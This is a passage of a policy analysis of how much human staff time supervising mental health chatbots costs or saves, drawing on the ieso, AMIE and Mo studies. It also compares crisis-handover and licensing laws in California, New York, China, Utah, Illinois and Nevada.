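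For a small service, fixed minutes can exceed all other supervision time. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is about ten minutes per conversation if there are 1,000 conversations and six seconds if there are 100,000. With 1,000 conversations, reviews and handovers would fill only about 12 of the 168 hours. A counsellor-only service that never closed would need the same cover, and with one counsellor on duty at a time, working without a pause, it could take at most 224 conversations a week. Below that number, the chatbot doesn't reduce the hours on duty.

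The saving also depends on how long a counsellor would have spent on the conversation. Calls to 988 last 14 minutes on average. If chatbot conversations replaced calls of that length and counsellors spent four minutes reading each transcript, the saving would be about 70% instead of 90%.

### If the user would not have seen a counsellor

All of these percentages assume that each chatbot conversation replaces one with a counsellor, which is false for many users. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only one in four people worldwide who need mental health treatment receives it. If the student would otherwise have talked to nobody, supervising her conversation adds human time.

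The next table shows the human minutes saved or added per conversation, depending on what share of the chatbot's conversations would otherwise have gone to a counsellor.

| Share that would have gone to a counsellor | One supervisor for five chats | Every transcript read | Review by exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35.6 saved | 40.6 saved | 44.3 saved |
| 25% | 1.8 saved | 6.8 saved | 10.5 saved |
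| 5% | 7.2 added | 2.2 added | 1.5 saved |
| 1% | 9.0 added | 4.0 added | 0.3 added |

The same calculation applies to a growing service. Suppose counsellors spend 75 hours a week holding 100 conversations, and a chatbot then takes over this work. If someone reads every transcript, the service can grow about tenfold, to just over 1,000 conversations a week, before it needs more than 75 hours of staff time. With review by exception, it can grow about sixtyfold, to roughly 6,200. Such growth is quite possible because a chatbot is available at any hour and usually costs the user little or nothing. A company may therefore truthfully claim that its chatbot saves 90% of staff time per conversation and still need more staff than before.

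### ieso's digital programme

ieso, a British company that provides therapy by text message for the National Health Service, recorded both symptoms and clinicians' time in a study of its digital programme for generalised anxiety. The programme is an app with 16 sessions, which participants had up to nine weeks to finish. A conversational agent guides people through it, mostly with text that clinicians wrote in advance.

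A clinician assessed everyone before they started using the app. Research coordinators called each participant every two weeks and told a clinician about any sign of risk or worrying scores on the regular questionnaires. Participants could request an appointment with a clinician and could have another at the end. The study does not describe anyone routinely reading the conversations.

In a non-randomised study, Palmer and colleagues gave the programme to 299 people and compared them with past patients who had similar symptoms, ages and physical health. The table gives the average fall in anxiety on the GAD-7, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

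| Group | Everyone who started | Those who completed enough treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ieso's programme | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Waiting for treatment | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Face-to-face therapy | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Therapy by text with a therapist | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Before the analysis, the researchers decided to count the programme as no worse than therapy if they could rule out a shortfall of 1.8 points or more. Among everyone who started, it passed this test against face-to-face therapy and narrowly failed it against therapy by text. The result for those who completed enough treatment is less useful, because that group leaves out many of the people the programme didn't suit.

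Clinicians spent an average of 97 minutes in sessions with each participant. A typical course of therapy for generalised anxiety in Britain has about eight appointments of 45 to 60 minutes, so the programme saved 73% to 80% of that time. The paper's headline claim of an eightfold reduction is based on a global average of about 15 appointments.

Of the 97 minutes, the initial assessment took 66, and discharge appointments took about 25 when averaged over everybody. Reviews during the programme, the closest thing to supervision, averaged only about five minutes per person because just 46 people had one.

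The formula should therefore also include time spent once on each user. A 66-minute assessment spread over 16 sessions adds about four minutes to each, roughly as much as reading every transcript. For someone who uses a chatbot only once, the assessment would take longer than the counsellor conversation the chatbot was meant to replace. A chatbot without assessments saves this time, but it also has to handle the kinds of users the ieso study excluded, who were people at significant risk of harm and people with more severe depression.

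The 97 minutes also don't include the coordinators' calls. A companion paper, *Acceptability of a Conversational Agent–Led Digital Program for Anxiety*, describes the coordinators as nonclinical staff, so their time costs less, but it still counts as human time. If each participant had four ten-minute calls, the total would rise to 137 minutes and the saving would fall to between 62% and 71%.

The study also illustrates the baseline problem. Only 91 of the 299 participants came from ieso's therapy referrals and could have switched to a therapist at any time. The others had answered advertisements or emails.

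| | If all 299 would have had therapy | If only the 91 would have had it |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy replaced | 1,794 to 2,392 hours | 546 to 728 hours |
| Clinician time in the programme | 483 hours | 483 hours |
| Saved | 1,311 to 1,909 hours | 63 to 245 hours |

In the second case, the coordinators' calls, which total about 200 hours, could use up the whole saving. Some people who answered advertisements would probably have found therapy elsewhere, so the true figure is likely to be between those in the two columns.

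ieso ran the study itself and paid participants up to £60 in vouchers, which may have encouraged them to continue. Matching can't adjust for motivation either. The clinician time is still more useful than an estimate, because ieso recorded it for real participants.

### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic chatbot

Google's experiments with AMIE, its diagnostic chatbot, tested two very different levels of supervision, and the study with real patients used the more expensive one. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 adults chatted with AMIE before an appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each chat in full over a video call, then discussed it with the patient and corrected any errors. A different clinician held the appointment as planned.

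The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat, and they commented to the patient about only three of the 100. Their supervision time was all in addition to the appointment. The transcript could have made the appointment shorter or better, and most clinicians who read it found it helpful, but in 16 of the 60 returned surveys, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read it. This level of supervision was reasonable for a first safety study, but an ordinary service that copied it would use more human time than a clinic without a chatbot.

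In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) removed the live supervisor. In these simulations, mentioned earlier, AMIE left diagnosis and advice to a physician. After each of 60 chats with actors playing patients, AMIE wrote a clinical note and a draft message. An experienced physician could then read the transcript, edit both texts, and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

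Overseeing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. This comparison across two studies is only approximate, but the saving is far below the 90% that the formula gives for reading every transcript. Besides reading, the physicians were told to work as if they would be responsible for the patient, and on average they thought there was a clinically significant reason to edit 40% of the sections they reviewed. AMIE's notes were also long.

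If supervising a chat takes 27 of the 45 minutes a counsellor would need to handle it, and 1% of chats still end in a handover, the service can grow by only about 64% before total human hours rise. If the supervisor instead reads the full transcript in four minutes, the service could grow tenfold. The efficiency gain therefore depends heavily on whether the supervisor skims a transcript or takes responsibility for it.

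The physicians' extra work may not have achieved much. Their edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of cases, including 21.7% in which they made it worse. Independent physicians judged that the message to the patient lacked the right edits in 43.3% of cases. However, the overseeing physicians consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented, and the ratings may not have captured these corrections. The overseeing physicians had no special training for the task, and Vedadi and colleagues expect that training would help. All of the paper's authors work for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

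The medical chatbot Mo requires even more steps. Physicians must rate its replies within 15 minutes, review the whole conversation at the end and then talk to the patient, according to *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024). In a randomised experiment with 926 cases, patients were slightly more satisfied when the service offered Mo, at 4.58 out of 5 compared with 4.42. Physicians rated 95% of Mo's conversations good or excellent and none as dangerous overall. Alan, the company behind Mo, can reasonably argue that its supervision is thorough, but three tasks per conversation reduce the time Mo can save physicians.

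None of these medical studies covers conversations about distress. The Boston study excluded patients whose main complaint concerned mental health, and Alan switches Mo off in a psychological emergency.

### Digital therapy with and without human support

Supervision may also keep people using the programme, a benefit the formula doesn't include. People often give up on digital programmes without support. Palmer and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of users typically still use a mental health app after a month. In their own study, 78% of participants reached the second module, which took a median of two weeks.

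They also compare their results with a meta-analysis of digital programmes without human support, which found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. The effect of ieso's programme, compared with waiting, was 0.8 among everyone who started. Human support may explain part of this difference, but so may the programme's content, the choice of participants and the payments. In the randomised trial of Limbic's app without a therapist, described earlier, people given the app used it far more than the comparison group used a digital workbook, but they improved no more.

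A fair test would randomly assign people to the same programme with or without support. Two older trials came close, but neither included a group without support, so they can't show how much the support contributed. *Internet Treatment for Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Robinson, Titov and colleagues, 2010) compared an online course with weekly support from a clinician, the same course with support from a technician, and delayed treatment among 150 people. *A RCT of a Transdiagnostic Internet-Delivered Treatment for Three Anxiety Disorders* (Johnston, Titov and colleagues, 2011) compared support from a clinician, support from a coach, and a waiting list among 131 people.

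Both trials concern the cost of each minute of supervision, not the number of minutes. If the weekly contact in Robinson and colleagues' ten-week course took ten minutes, it would total 100 minutes per person, about the same as the clinician time in ieso's programme. Using technicians would make those minutes cheaper without reducing them, and would free clinicians for other patients. A technician who notices a sign of suicide risk still needs to be able to call a clinician, so this works best when such calls are rare.

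### The argument that oversight limits autonomy

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, argue that the need for human oversight limits how far AI can act by itself in healthcare. They interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. Their argument, set out as premises, is as follows.

1. Healthcare tolerates few errors, and current AI systems still make errors that are hard to predict.
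2. Existing tests can't establish in advance that a system is safe enough to act alone.
3. Clinicians remain legally and ethically responsible for what happens to the patient, whether or not they used AI.
4. A clinician therefore has to review what the system produces.
5. A system that needs this review isn't autonomous, and the supply of reviewers limits how widely anyone can use it.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that AI will go on assisting clinicians rather than replacing them until the rules on accountability and liability change.

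The first premise is hard to dispute. One interviewee described a system that, when asked which clinical trials a patient could join, sometimes listed four and sometimes none. The second premise is true of most existing tests, which measure answers to exam-style questions more often than behaviour over a long conversation. Another interviewee said that "verification is probably a bigger bottleneck than generation." Services can still learn a good deal from a random sample of real conversations, as the audit of Ash did. But that sample isn't available until after launch, so somebody has to supervise the first users' conversations.

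The third premise leads to what Aránguiz Dias and colleagues call a "double bind". They say that under American malpractice law, a physician may be blamed both for following harmful advice from an AI system and for ignoring helpful advice.

The fourth step is the weakest, because being responsible for a conversation doesn't always mean reading it. Vedadi and colleagues point out that physicians already oversee nurse practitioners in several ways. Under some agreements, nurse practitioners see patients independently and the physician audits some of the records, which is close to review by exception. Physicians can delegate in this way partly because nurse practitioners are licensed and can be held to account. Neither is true of a chatbot, so the comparison shows only that someone can be responsible for work without reviewing all of it.

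Nearly every interviewee reported that current clinical systems work under human oversight, but most of the 21 mental health chatbot studies in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review reported no human monitoring during use. Most of the interviewees worked for academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions, where patients are already in a clinician's care. Many consumer chatbots have launched without such oversight, so for them the argument for oversight is about what operators ought to do.

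The fifth premise is partly right. One interviewee described an AI assistant that helps clinicians program brain implants. It cuts their time per patient from 15 minutes to five, although they still review every setting. Complete review therefore leaves room for a saving, in this case two-thirds, but it also limits how large the saving can be. If the five minutes are all review, a better model can save more time only by making the review quicker or leading the clinician to skip some of it.

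*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes a less demanding minimum. The patient or a clinician must be able to ask for a human review before anyone acts on a diagnosis. If 5% of users asked and each review took ten minutes, reviews would add half a minute per conversation on average. This minimum suits diagnosis better than conversations about distress, where a reply can do harm as soon as the user reads it. The student might also not ask for a review because they didn't realise that a kind reply about sleep had missed the point.

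### Reducing supervision as evidence accumulates

A service can have staff read every conversation at first, then fewer once the results justify it. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a year, and staff read the first 3,000 in full. If they find no serious failures, and we assume they would recognise any they read, they can rule out a serious failure rate above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The service then changes to review by exception.

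Reading the 3,000 conversations at four minutes each takes 200 hours. This raises the year's average human time per conversation from 0.72 to 0.84 minutes, so the saving is still 98%. If the company changed the underlying model every month and staff read another 3,000 conversations each time, the average would be 2.1 minutes and the saving 95%. This much reading is clearly manageable for a busy service. A service with only 3,000 conversations a year would have to read every conversation for the whole year, and start again if the model changed.

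Neither Mo nor AMIE had its supervision tapered. Alan opened Mo first to its own employees, then to a small proportion of its members, and finally to half of them, expanding access only after Mo had met set targets for safety and stability. Physicians continued to review every message as access widened. In the Boston study of AMIE, the researchers paused after ten patients to check that supervision was working, then supervised the other 90 in the same way.

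That caution was justified because, by the rule of three, no safety stops in 100 conversations means only that the true rate is probably below 3%. That is far too little evidence to stop supervising a mental health chatbot.

Tapering is also risky because a company under pressure to cut costs has a reason to find the evidence sufficient, and once it has let its reviewers go, it can't easily return to full reading. It should therefore decide before launch what result will allow less supervision and what will bring full reading back, such as a new model, a new group of users or a serious missed case. If a company builds its mental health app on another firm's model, that firm may update the model without the company asking for it.

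### More help from the same hours

Another reply to Aránguiz Dias and colleagues is that saving staff hours may be the wrong goal. Even if staff read every conversation in full, the same hours support about ten times as many conversations, and a service with a long waiting list might want to employ more staff to reach even more people.

Whether that's a good use of their time depends on how much each conversation helps. With full reading, the chatbot does more good in total if each of its conversations helps more than about a tenth as much as one with a counsellor. ieso's results suggest that this threshold is easy to meet for people with anxiety who are not in crisis. Compared with waiting, its programme reduced anxiety by 3.5 points among everyone who started, while face-to-face therapy reduced it by 4.1. If the therapy patients had the typical eight appointments, the programme achieved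 roughly three to four times as much improvement per clinician hour as therapy did, or two to three times as much if the coordinators' calls are included.

An average of this kind is a poor measure of how well the service helps the student after she writes about suicide. One conversation with a counsellor may help her far more than ten with a chatbot, and a service that helps 1,000 people moderately well can still fail her. This is a reason to protect the time set aside for handovers as use grows, rather than spend it reading more transcripts.

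Supervision may also be worthwhile if it improves the service, even if it saves no time. Mo's patients, for example, were slightly more satisfied. But the physicians who oversaw AMIE did not reliably improve its diagnoses, so an operator shouldn't count better quality as a benefit until it has measured the improvement.

### The cost of a missed case

So far the formula has counted only staff time, which makes the least supervision look best. To include the harm from mistakes, the cost per conversation becomes:

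(human minutes × cost of a minute) + (share of conversations with a missed case × cost of a missed case)

If 100 of 10,000 conversations involve someone who needs a human counsellor, a detector with 95% sensitivity misses five of them. Paying staff to read all 9,826 unflagged conversations as well, at four minutes each, adds about 655 hours of work. If staff recognise 70% of the missed cases, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, they will find three or four of the five. Each additional person found therefore takes about 187 hours of reading, which costs about $9,400 at $50 an hour.

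Many people would consider that a reasonable price for finding someone at risk of suicide, but a person the detector missed may still have received help from the chatbot. In the audit of Ash, the chatbot gave crisis contacts in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that its classifier missed. If only three in every 80 missed people go without any help, finding one of them by reading everything takes about 5,000 hours and costs about $250,000. That money could instead pay for many extra counsellors or for work on a better detector. The higher figure applies only if a helpline number counts as enough help, which it probably doesn't for someone who would never call a helpline.

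Readers who see a transcript the next morning may reach the person too late, so part of the 655 hours would be spent without preventing harm. Live supervision avoids this delay but takes much more staff time. If one supervisor watches five 45-minute chats at once, 10,000 conversations take 1,500 hours to supervise.

Liability affects both halves of this formula. A company that expects to pay heavily for a missed case has a reason to supervise more, and a reviewer who is personally liable will take longer over each conversation and escalate more of them. If liability raised the reading time from four minutes to ten and the share escalated from 1% to 5%, full reading would take 12.3 minutes per conversation and save 73% instead of 90%.

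A company's own version of the formula may also leave out losses that fall on other people. If the company pays nothing when its chatbot misses a case, the second half of its formula is zero, and its cheapest option is no supervision. The user and her family still bear the harm, and a crisis line or hospital may have to put in the hours the company saved.

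## What laws and professional bodies require

A law can make a company pay when its chatbot fails to recognise someone at risk, or require the company to involve people from the start. The laws passed so far differ greatly in how much human involvement they require. An automatic message satisfies some of them, while others allow only licensed professionals to provide therapy. None of the laws in the table requires a counsellor to take over a conversation.

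| Place | Human involvement required | In force since | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None beyond a referral message | January 2026 | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York | None beyond a referral message | November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day |
| China | Contact with a guardian or emergency contact | 15 July 2026 | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan |
| Utah | Licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot, if the company wants a legal defence | 7 May 2025 | Up to $2,500 per violation |
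| Illinois | A licensed professional conducts the therapy | 1 August 2025 | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | A licensed professional provides the care | 1 July 2025 | Up to $15,000 per violation |

### Referral laws in American states

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* covers companion chatbots, broadly those that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs. Operators may not let these chatbots talk with users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, but the law does not require anyone at the company to read what users write. According to the wording reproduced by GovBuddy, the protocol must include a notification that refers the user to crisis services, such as a suicide hotline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that operators must also publish the protocol on their websites.

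From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes data from them, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. However, the number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a detector works. In the earlier example of a million conversations with a prevalence of 0.15%, the detector would trigger about 9,400 referrals, most of them mistaken. If its sensitivity fell from 95% to 50%, it would miss ten times as many people, but referrals would fall by only 7%.

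New York's law, S3008C, is similar. Its main duties are to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, both passed in 2026, take effect on 1 January 2027. They also focus on acute harms such as suicide and self-harm, and add restrictions on manipulating minors, for example with messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user had abandoned it.

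Under these laws, the student would get a helpline number after her last message if the detector worked. That is better than nothing, but in the Dutch trial only about a third of participants who finished clicked through to the helpline.

### The takeover duty that China dropped

China came closest to requiring a live handover. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for comment, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), that would have required a person to take over when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. The provider would also have had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact and cover human takeovers in its safety assessments.

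The final rules drop the takeover duty. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), which translates most of the final text into English, describes this as one of several changes that made the rules more flexible. The safety assessment now covers "intervention management" instead of human takeovers.

Two levels of duty remain. If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must promptly generate soothing messages and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly expresses an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Software could probably do all of this. Providers must also have enough content-management staff for the size and type of their service, but those staff don't have to talk to users.

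Providers must now ask all users for necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The draft required only minors and older people to name a guardian or emergency contact when they registered, so the duty to contact someone now covers more users. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, by comparison, is optional.

It isn't clear what would happen to the student under the Chinese rules. She has written that she is thinking about suicide, but not that she intends to attempt it, so a provider might decide that soothing messages were enough. If the provider did contact someone, it might be one of her parents, who she believes would be better off without her to worry about. A counsellor could ask her about this before contacting anyone.

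The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and sustain an emotional relationship with the user, including services that offer emotional support. They exclude customer service, question-answering and work assistants, unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. Health services must also follow the health authorities' rules.

Under Article 30 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026, Japanese translation), a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can face a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and an order to stop the service. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. The maximum is about $30,000, which would pay for less than four weeks of having one counsellor on duty day and night at $50 an hour. A large company will therefore worry much more about an order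 to stop the service than about the fine.

### Utah's legal defence

Utah, by contrast, offers companies legal protection if they follow good practice. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) covers generative chatbots that hold conversations similar to those with a licensed therapist, if the company claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbots can provide therapy or help with mental health conditions. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, whenever a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks.

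Human involvement comes in through the legal defence. If the state accuses a company of unlicensed or unprofessional practice, the company can defend itself by showing that it had filed a written safety policy and was following it. The policy must describe, among other things, how the company:

- involves licensed therapists in development and review
- tests the chatbot before launch and regularly afterwards
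- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm
- arranges regular, objective reviews of safety and accuracy

The law fits review by exception well, since therapists can review the system without reading every conversation. But it doesn't require the real-time response to come from a person, and it sets no limit on how many cases the detector may miss. The tests are also supposed to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. A company would struggle to prove this without knowing how often therapy harms patients.

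Utah's law defines generative AI as producing unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight". A hybrid service whose counsellors approve every reply could therefore argue that its tool isn't a mental health chatbot under the law. The state might disagree, because the software still generates the replies by itself.

Utah's privacy rules also affect handovers. A company may not share users' messages or identifiable health information with third parties, with two exceptions for health information. It may share this with a healthcare provider who requests it with the user's consent, or with a contractor who needs it to make the chatbot work. A service that wants to send transcripts to an outside crisis line should therefore sign a contract and arrange consent beforehand. China also generally requires consent before a provider shares chat data with anyone else.

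### Illinois and Nevada

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for administration, such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks such as keeping records. They remain fully responsible for its output and must review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation it generates.

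Illinois law bars licensed professionals from letting AI interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. The ban applies even if a clinician checks every reply. A company in Illinois that offered therapy through a chatbot could therefore break the law even with as much supervision as Therabot had in its trial.

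It is unclear whether copilots are allowed. The clause on approval suggests that a professional can use AI suggestions after reviewing them. But the permitted supporting tasks exclude therapeutic communication, and AI may draft general messages only if they contain no therapeutic advice. A cautious clinic would not use a copilot to write to clients about their problems.

The law also prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this could cover software that flags suicidal thoughts. Legislators may not have intended that, but a clinic that wanted to be sure of complying would have to stop using software to detect which conversations need attention. The state should clarify the clause, because it could make clients less safe.

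Nevada restricts professionals even more tightly. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits them from using AI in connection with providing care directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative support, but they must personally check that any records or session notes it produces are accurate. Their licensing board can discipline them for violations.

Nevada prohibits companies from offering an AI system that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and from suggesting that their system can provide such care. The state's public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of school counsellors, psychologists or social workers.

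The words "specifically programmed" probably exclude general-purpose chatbots. If so, the student in Nevada could discuss her suicidal thoughts with one that nobody supervises, but a company could not offer her a chatbot built to provide therapy, even if a clinician read every reply.

### Medical-device rules and professional guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, designers must make it possible for people to monitor the system, override its output and stop it. The people overseeing it must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't require anyone to read every output, and the amount of oversight should match the risk, so reviewing all outputs or only some of them could qualify.

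A mental health chatbot is likely to count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent safety assessment before sale. This depends largely on whether its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disorder. A chatbot for everyday stress will often fall outside the high-risk rules, although it must still disclose that it is AI. Software that ranks people waiting for a crisis service could also be high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients.

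None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A therapy chatbot may therefore have almost two more years before Article 14 applies to it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates software that its maker intends as a treatment for a disorder. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. The committee can recommend that chatbots escalate conversations to a person, but only the FDA can make this a condition of selling a device. According to the May 2026 review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, the FDA was still considering how to oversee these tools.

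Professional guidance gives general principles. Scult and colleagues cite 2025 guidance from the American Psychological Association (APA) that emphasises substantive oversight by clinicians. It can influence what psychologists consider good practice, but it doesn't bind a software company that employs no psychologists.

British rules, like the FDA's, depend on the product's purpose. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, published guidance in 2025 on when digital mental health tools count as medical devices. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI in health states that people should remain in control of medical decisions. Neither document specifies how quickly a counsellor should answer a suicidal user, the detail a hybrid service most needs to plan its staffing.

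### One service under two laws

Suppose a company runs a therapy chatbot that also counts as a companion. It has 10,000 conversations a week, each lasting 45 minutes, and 1% of them need a counsellor.

California's law requires the company to have a detector that triggers a referral message. The detector from the earlier examples would trigger that message in about 174 conversations a week, and staff would not have to read any of them. Illinois prohibits the chatbot from providing the therapy, so licensed professionals would have to hold all 10,000 conversations, which would take 7,500 hours a week.

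The table adds two possible rules between these extremes: a takeover duty like the one in China's draft and a duty to approve every chatbot reply.

| Rule | Work for staff | Hours a week | Staff working 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral message, as in California | None in the conversations | 0 | 0 |
| Human takeover, as in China's draft | Two counsellors on duty day and night | 336 | 12 |
| Approval of every reply | 33 replies per conversation, at 15 seconds each | 1,375 | 46 |
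| Therapy only from professionals, as in Illinois | The whole conversation | 7,500 | 250 |

The takeovers would fill only 75 hours a week. But if arrivals were steady and only one counsellor were on duty, the mean wait would be about 36 minutes, by which time the user would probably have left. A second counsellor would cut the wait to a little over two minutes. A law that required human takeover but set no maximum wait would let the company employ half as many counsellors, and it would be of little use to most people in a crisis.

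If the company could afford only 12 people, it could provide takeovers for all 10,000 conversations. In Illinois the same 12 people, if licensed, could hold 480 conversations. Those 480 users would have a professional throughout, but the company would have to turn away the other 9,520, some of whom would probably use a general chatbot instead.

### Calling the service wellness or coaching

A company may be able to avoid the stricter rules by describing its chatbot differently. How well this works depends on whether the rules are based on the company's claims or on what the chatbot does.

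The Illinois Act exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. A company might try to use this exemption by calling its product a wellness coach and adding a notice that it isn't therapy, but a court may not accept that a chatbot is "material" in the same way as a workbook. The Act also defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, and a wellness coach marketed as a way to reduce anxiety may fit that definition. Peer support is exempt too, but the Act defines it as a service from people with lived experience of mental health problems or recovery from substance use, and a chatbot has no such experience.

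Nevada's exemption covers advertisements and statements about self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care. It doesn't clearly cover the chatbot itself, so a company that advertised its chatbot as self-help could still break the law by programming it to provide therapy.

A label alone doesn't exempt a chatbot from Utah's chatbot rules if a reasonable person would still believe that it can help them manage a mental health condition. The rules don't apply to tools that only give scripted output, such as guided meditations, or that only analyse what someone writes to connect them with a human therapist.

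California's law is harder to avoid because it depends on whether the chatbot can act as a companion, regardless of whether the company calls it therapy. China's rules similarly cover sustained emotional interaction, whatever the company calls the service.

Grow Therapy's coach shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. Its designers present its techniques to clients as skill practice, not treatment. But its instructions draw on cognitive behavioural therapy and other established treatments, and its users are already therapy clients. In Illinois, therapeutic communication includes giving strategies designed to achieve mental health outcomes in a professional setting, so the coach's work might fall under that definition despite its name.

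To avoid the strict rules for therapy providers, a company may also remove the clinicians who review its conversations or stop its chatbot from asking about suicide, which can make the service less safe. A better law would apply the same minimum crisis duties to any chatbot that regularly talks with people about their distress, whatever its maker calls it.

### The case for strict rules

The main argument for requiring a licensed professional is that someone must be answerable for the care. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's social workers' association (NASW-NV), objects to companies that offer "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. A client can complain to a licensing board about a therapist, and the board can stop that therapist from practising, but it has no such power over a chatbot.

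Strict rules also protect people who can't judge a product's quality. A user in distress may assume that a product called a therapist has passed some test, when nobody outside the company has checked it. The review by Olisaeloka and colleagues supports this concern. Crisis referral procedures were underdeveloped in most of the 21 studies, and the recorded failures included missed suicidal thoughts.

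However, this evidence supports better crisis procedures and monitoring more than having a professional in every conversation. None of the studies compared a chatbot under an approval rule with the same chatbot under lighter supervision.

The supporters of these laws also have an interest in the outcome. *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (National Law Review, 2025) quotes the Illinois law's stated aims, which include protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. The Illinois social workers' association called the law a win for "public protection and professional integrity", according to Southern Illinois Now. Therapists may well be right about the risks, but legislators should ask for evidence that would persuade someone whose job wasn't at stake.

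### The case against them

The main objection to strict rules is that they leave some people with no help. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. This is advocacy from a think tank that generally opposes regulation, and the evidence doesn't show that the treatment is safe. The Therabot trial found a benefit, but staff supervised every reply. Nevada's law would stop a company from offering even that supervised version as therapy.

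Another objection to banning specialised chatbots is that people will use unsupervised general ones instead, as many already do. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a survey of American adults with mental health conditions in which nearly half of those who used language models had used them for psychological support. A ban that leaves general chatbots available may therefore remove the better-supervised option.

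The survey doesn't show that bans cause people to switch, and good evidence on this is scarce. The closest example is from China. Just Security reports that Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, announced in early July that they would shut down the AI characters their users had created, around the time the new rules took effect. Some users were grieving for characters modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance, Doubao's owner, directed its users to another of its apps, which is built around such characters, and smaller apps kept running.

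Users therefore had an alternative, but the article doesn't report how many used it. These chatbots were also companions, and people may be more attached to a companion than to a therapy chatbot for managing anxiety.

Researchers could study the effects of the Illinois and Nevada laws by surveying people there and in similar states without such laws, asking whether those who wanted help found a therapist, used a general chatbot or did without. They could also compare the number of contacts crisis lines received before and after the laws took effect. The case for allowing supervised chatbots would be much stronger if many people had moved to general ones. If most had found a therapist, legislators would have better evidence for the laws than they had when they passed them.
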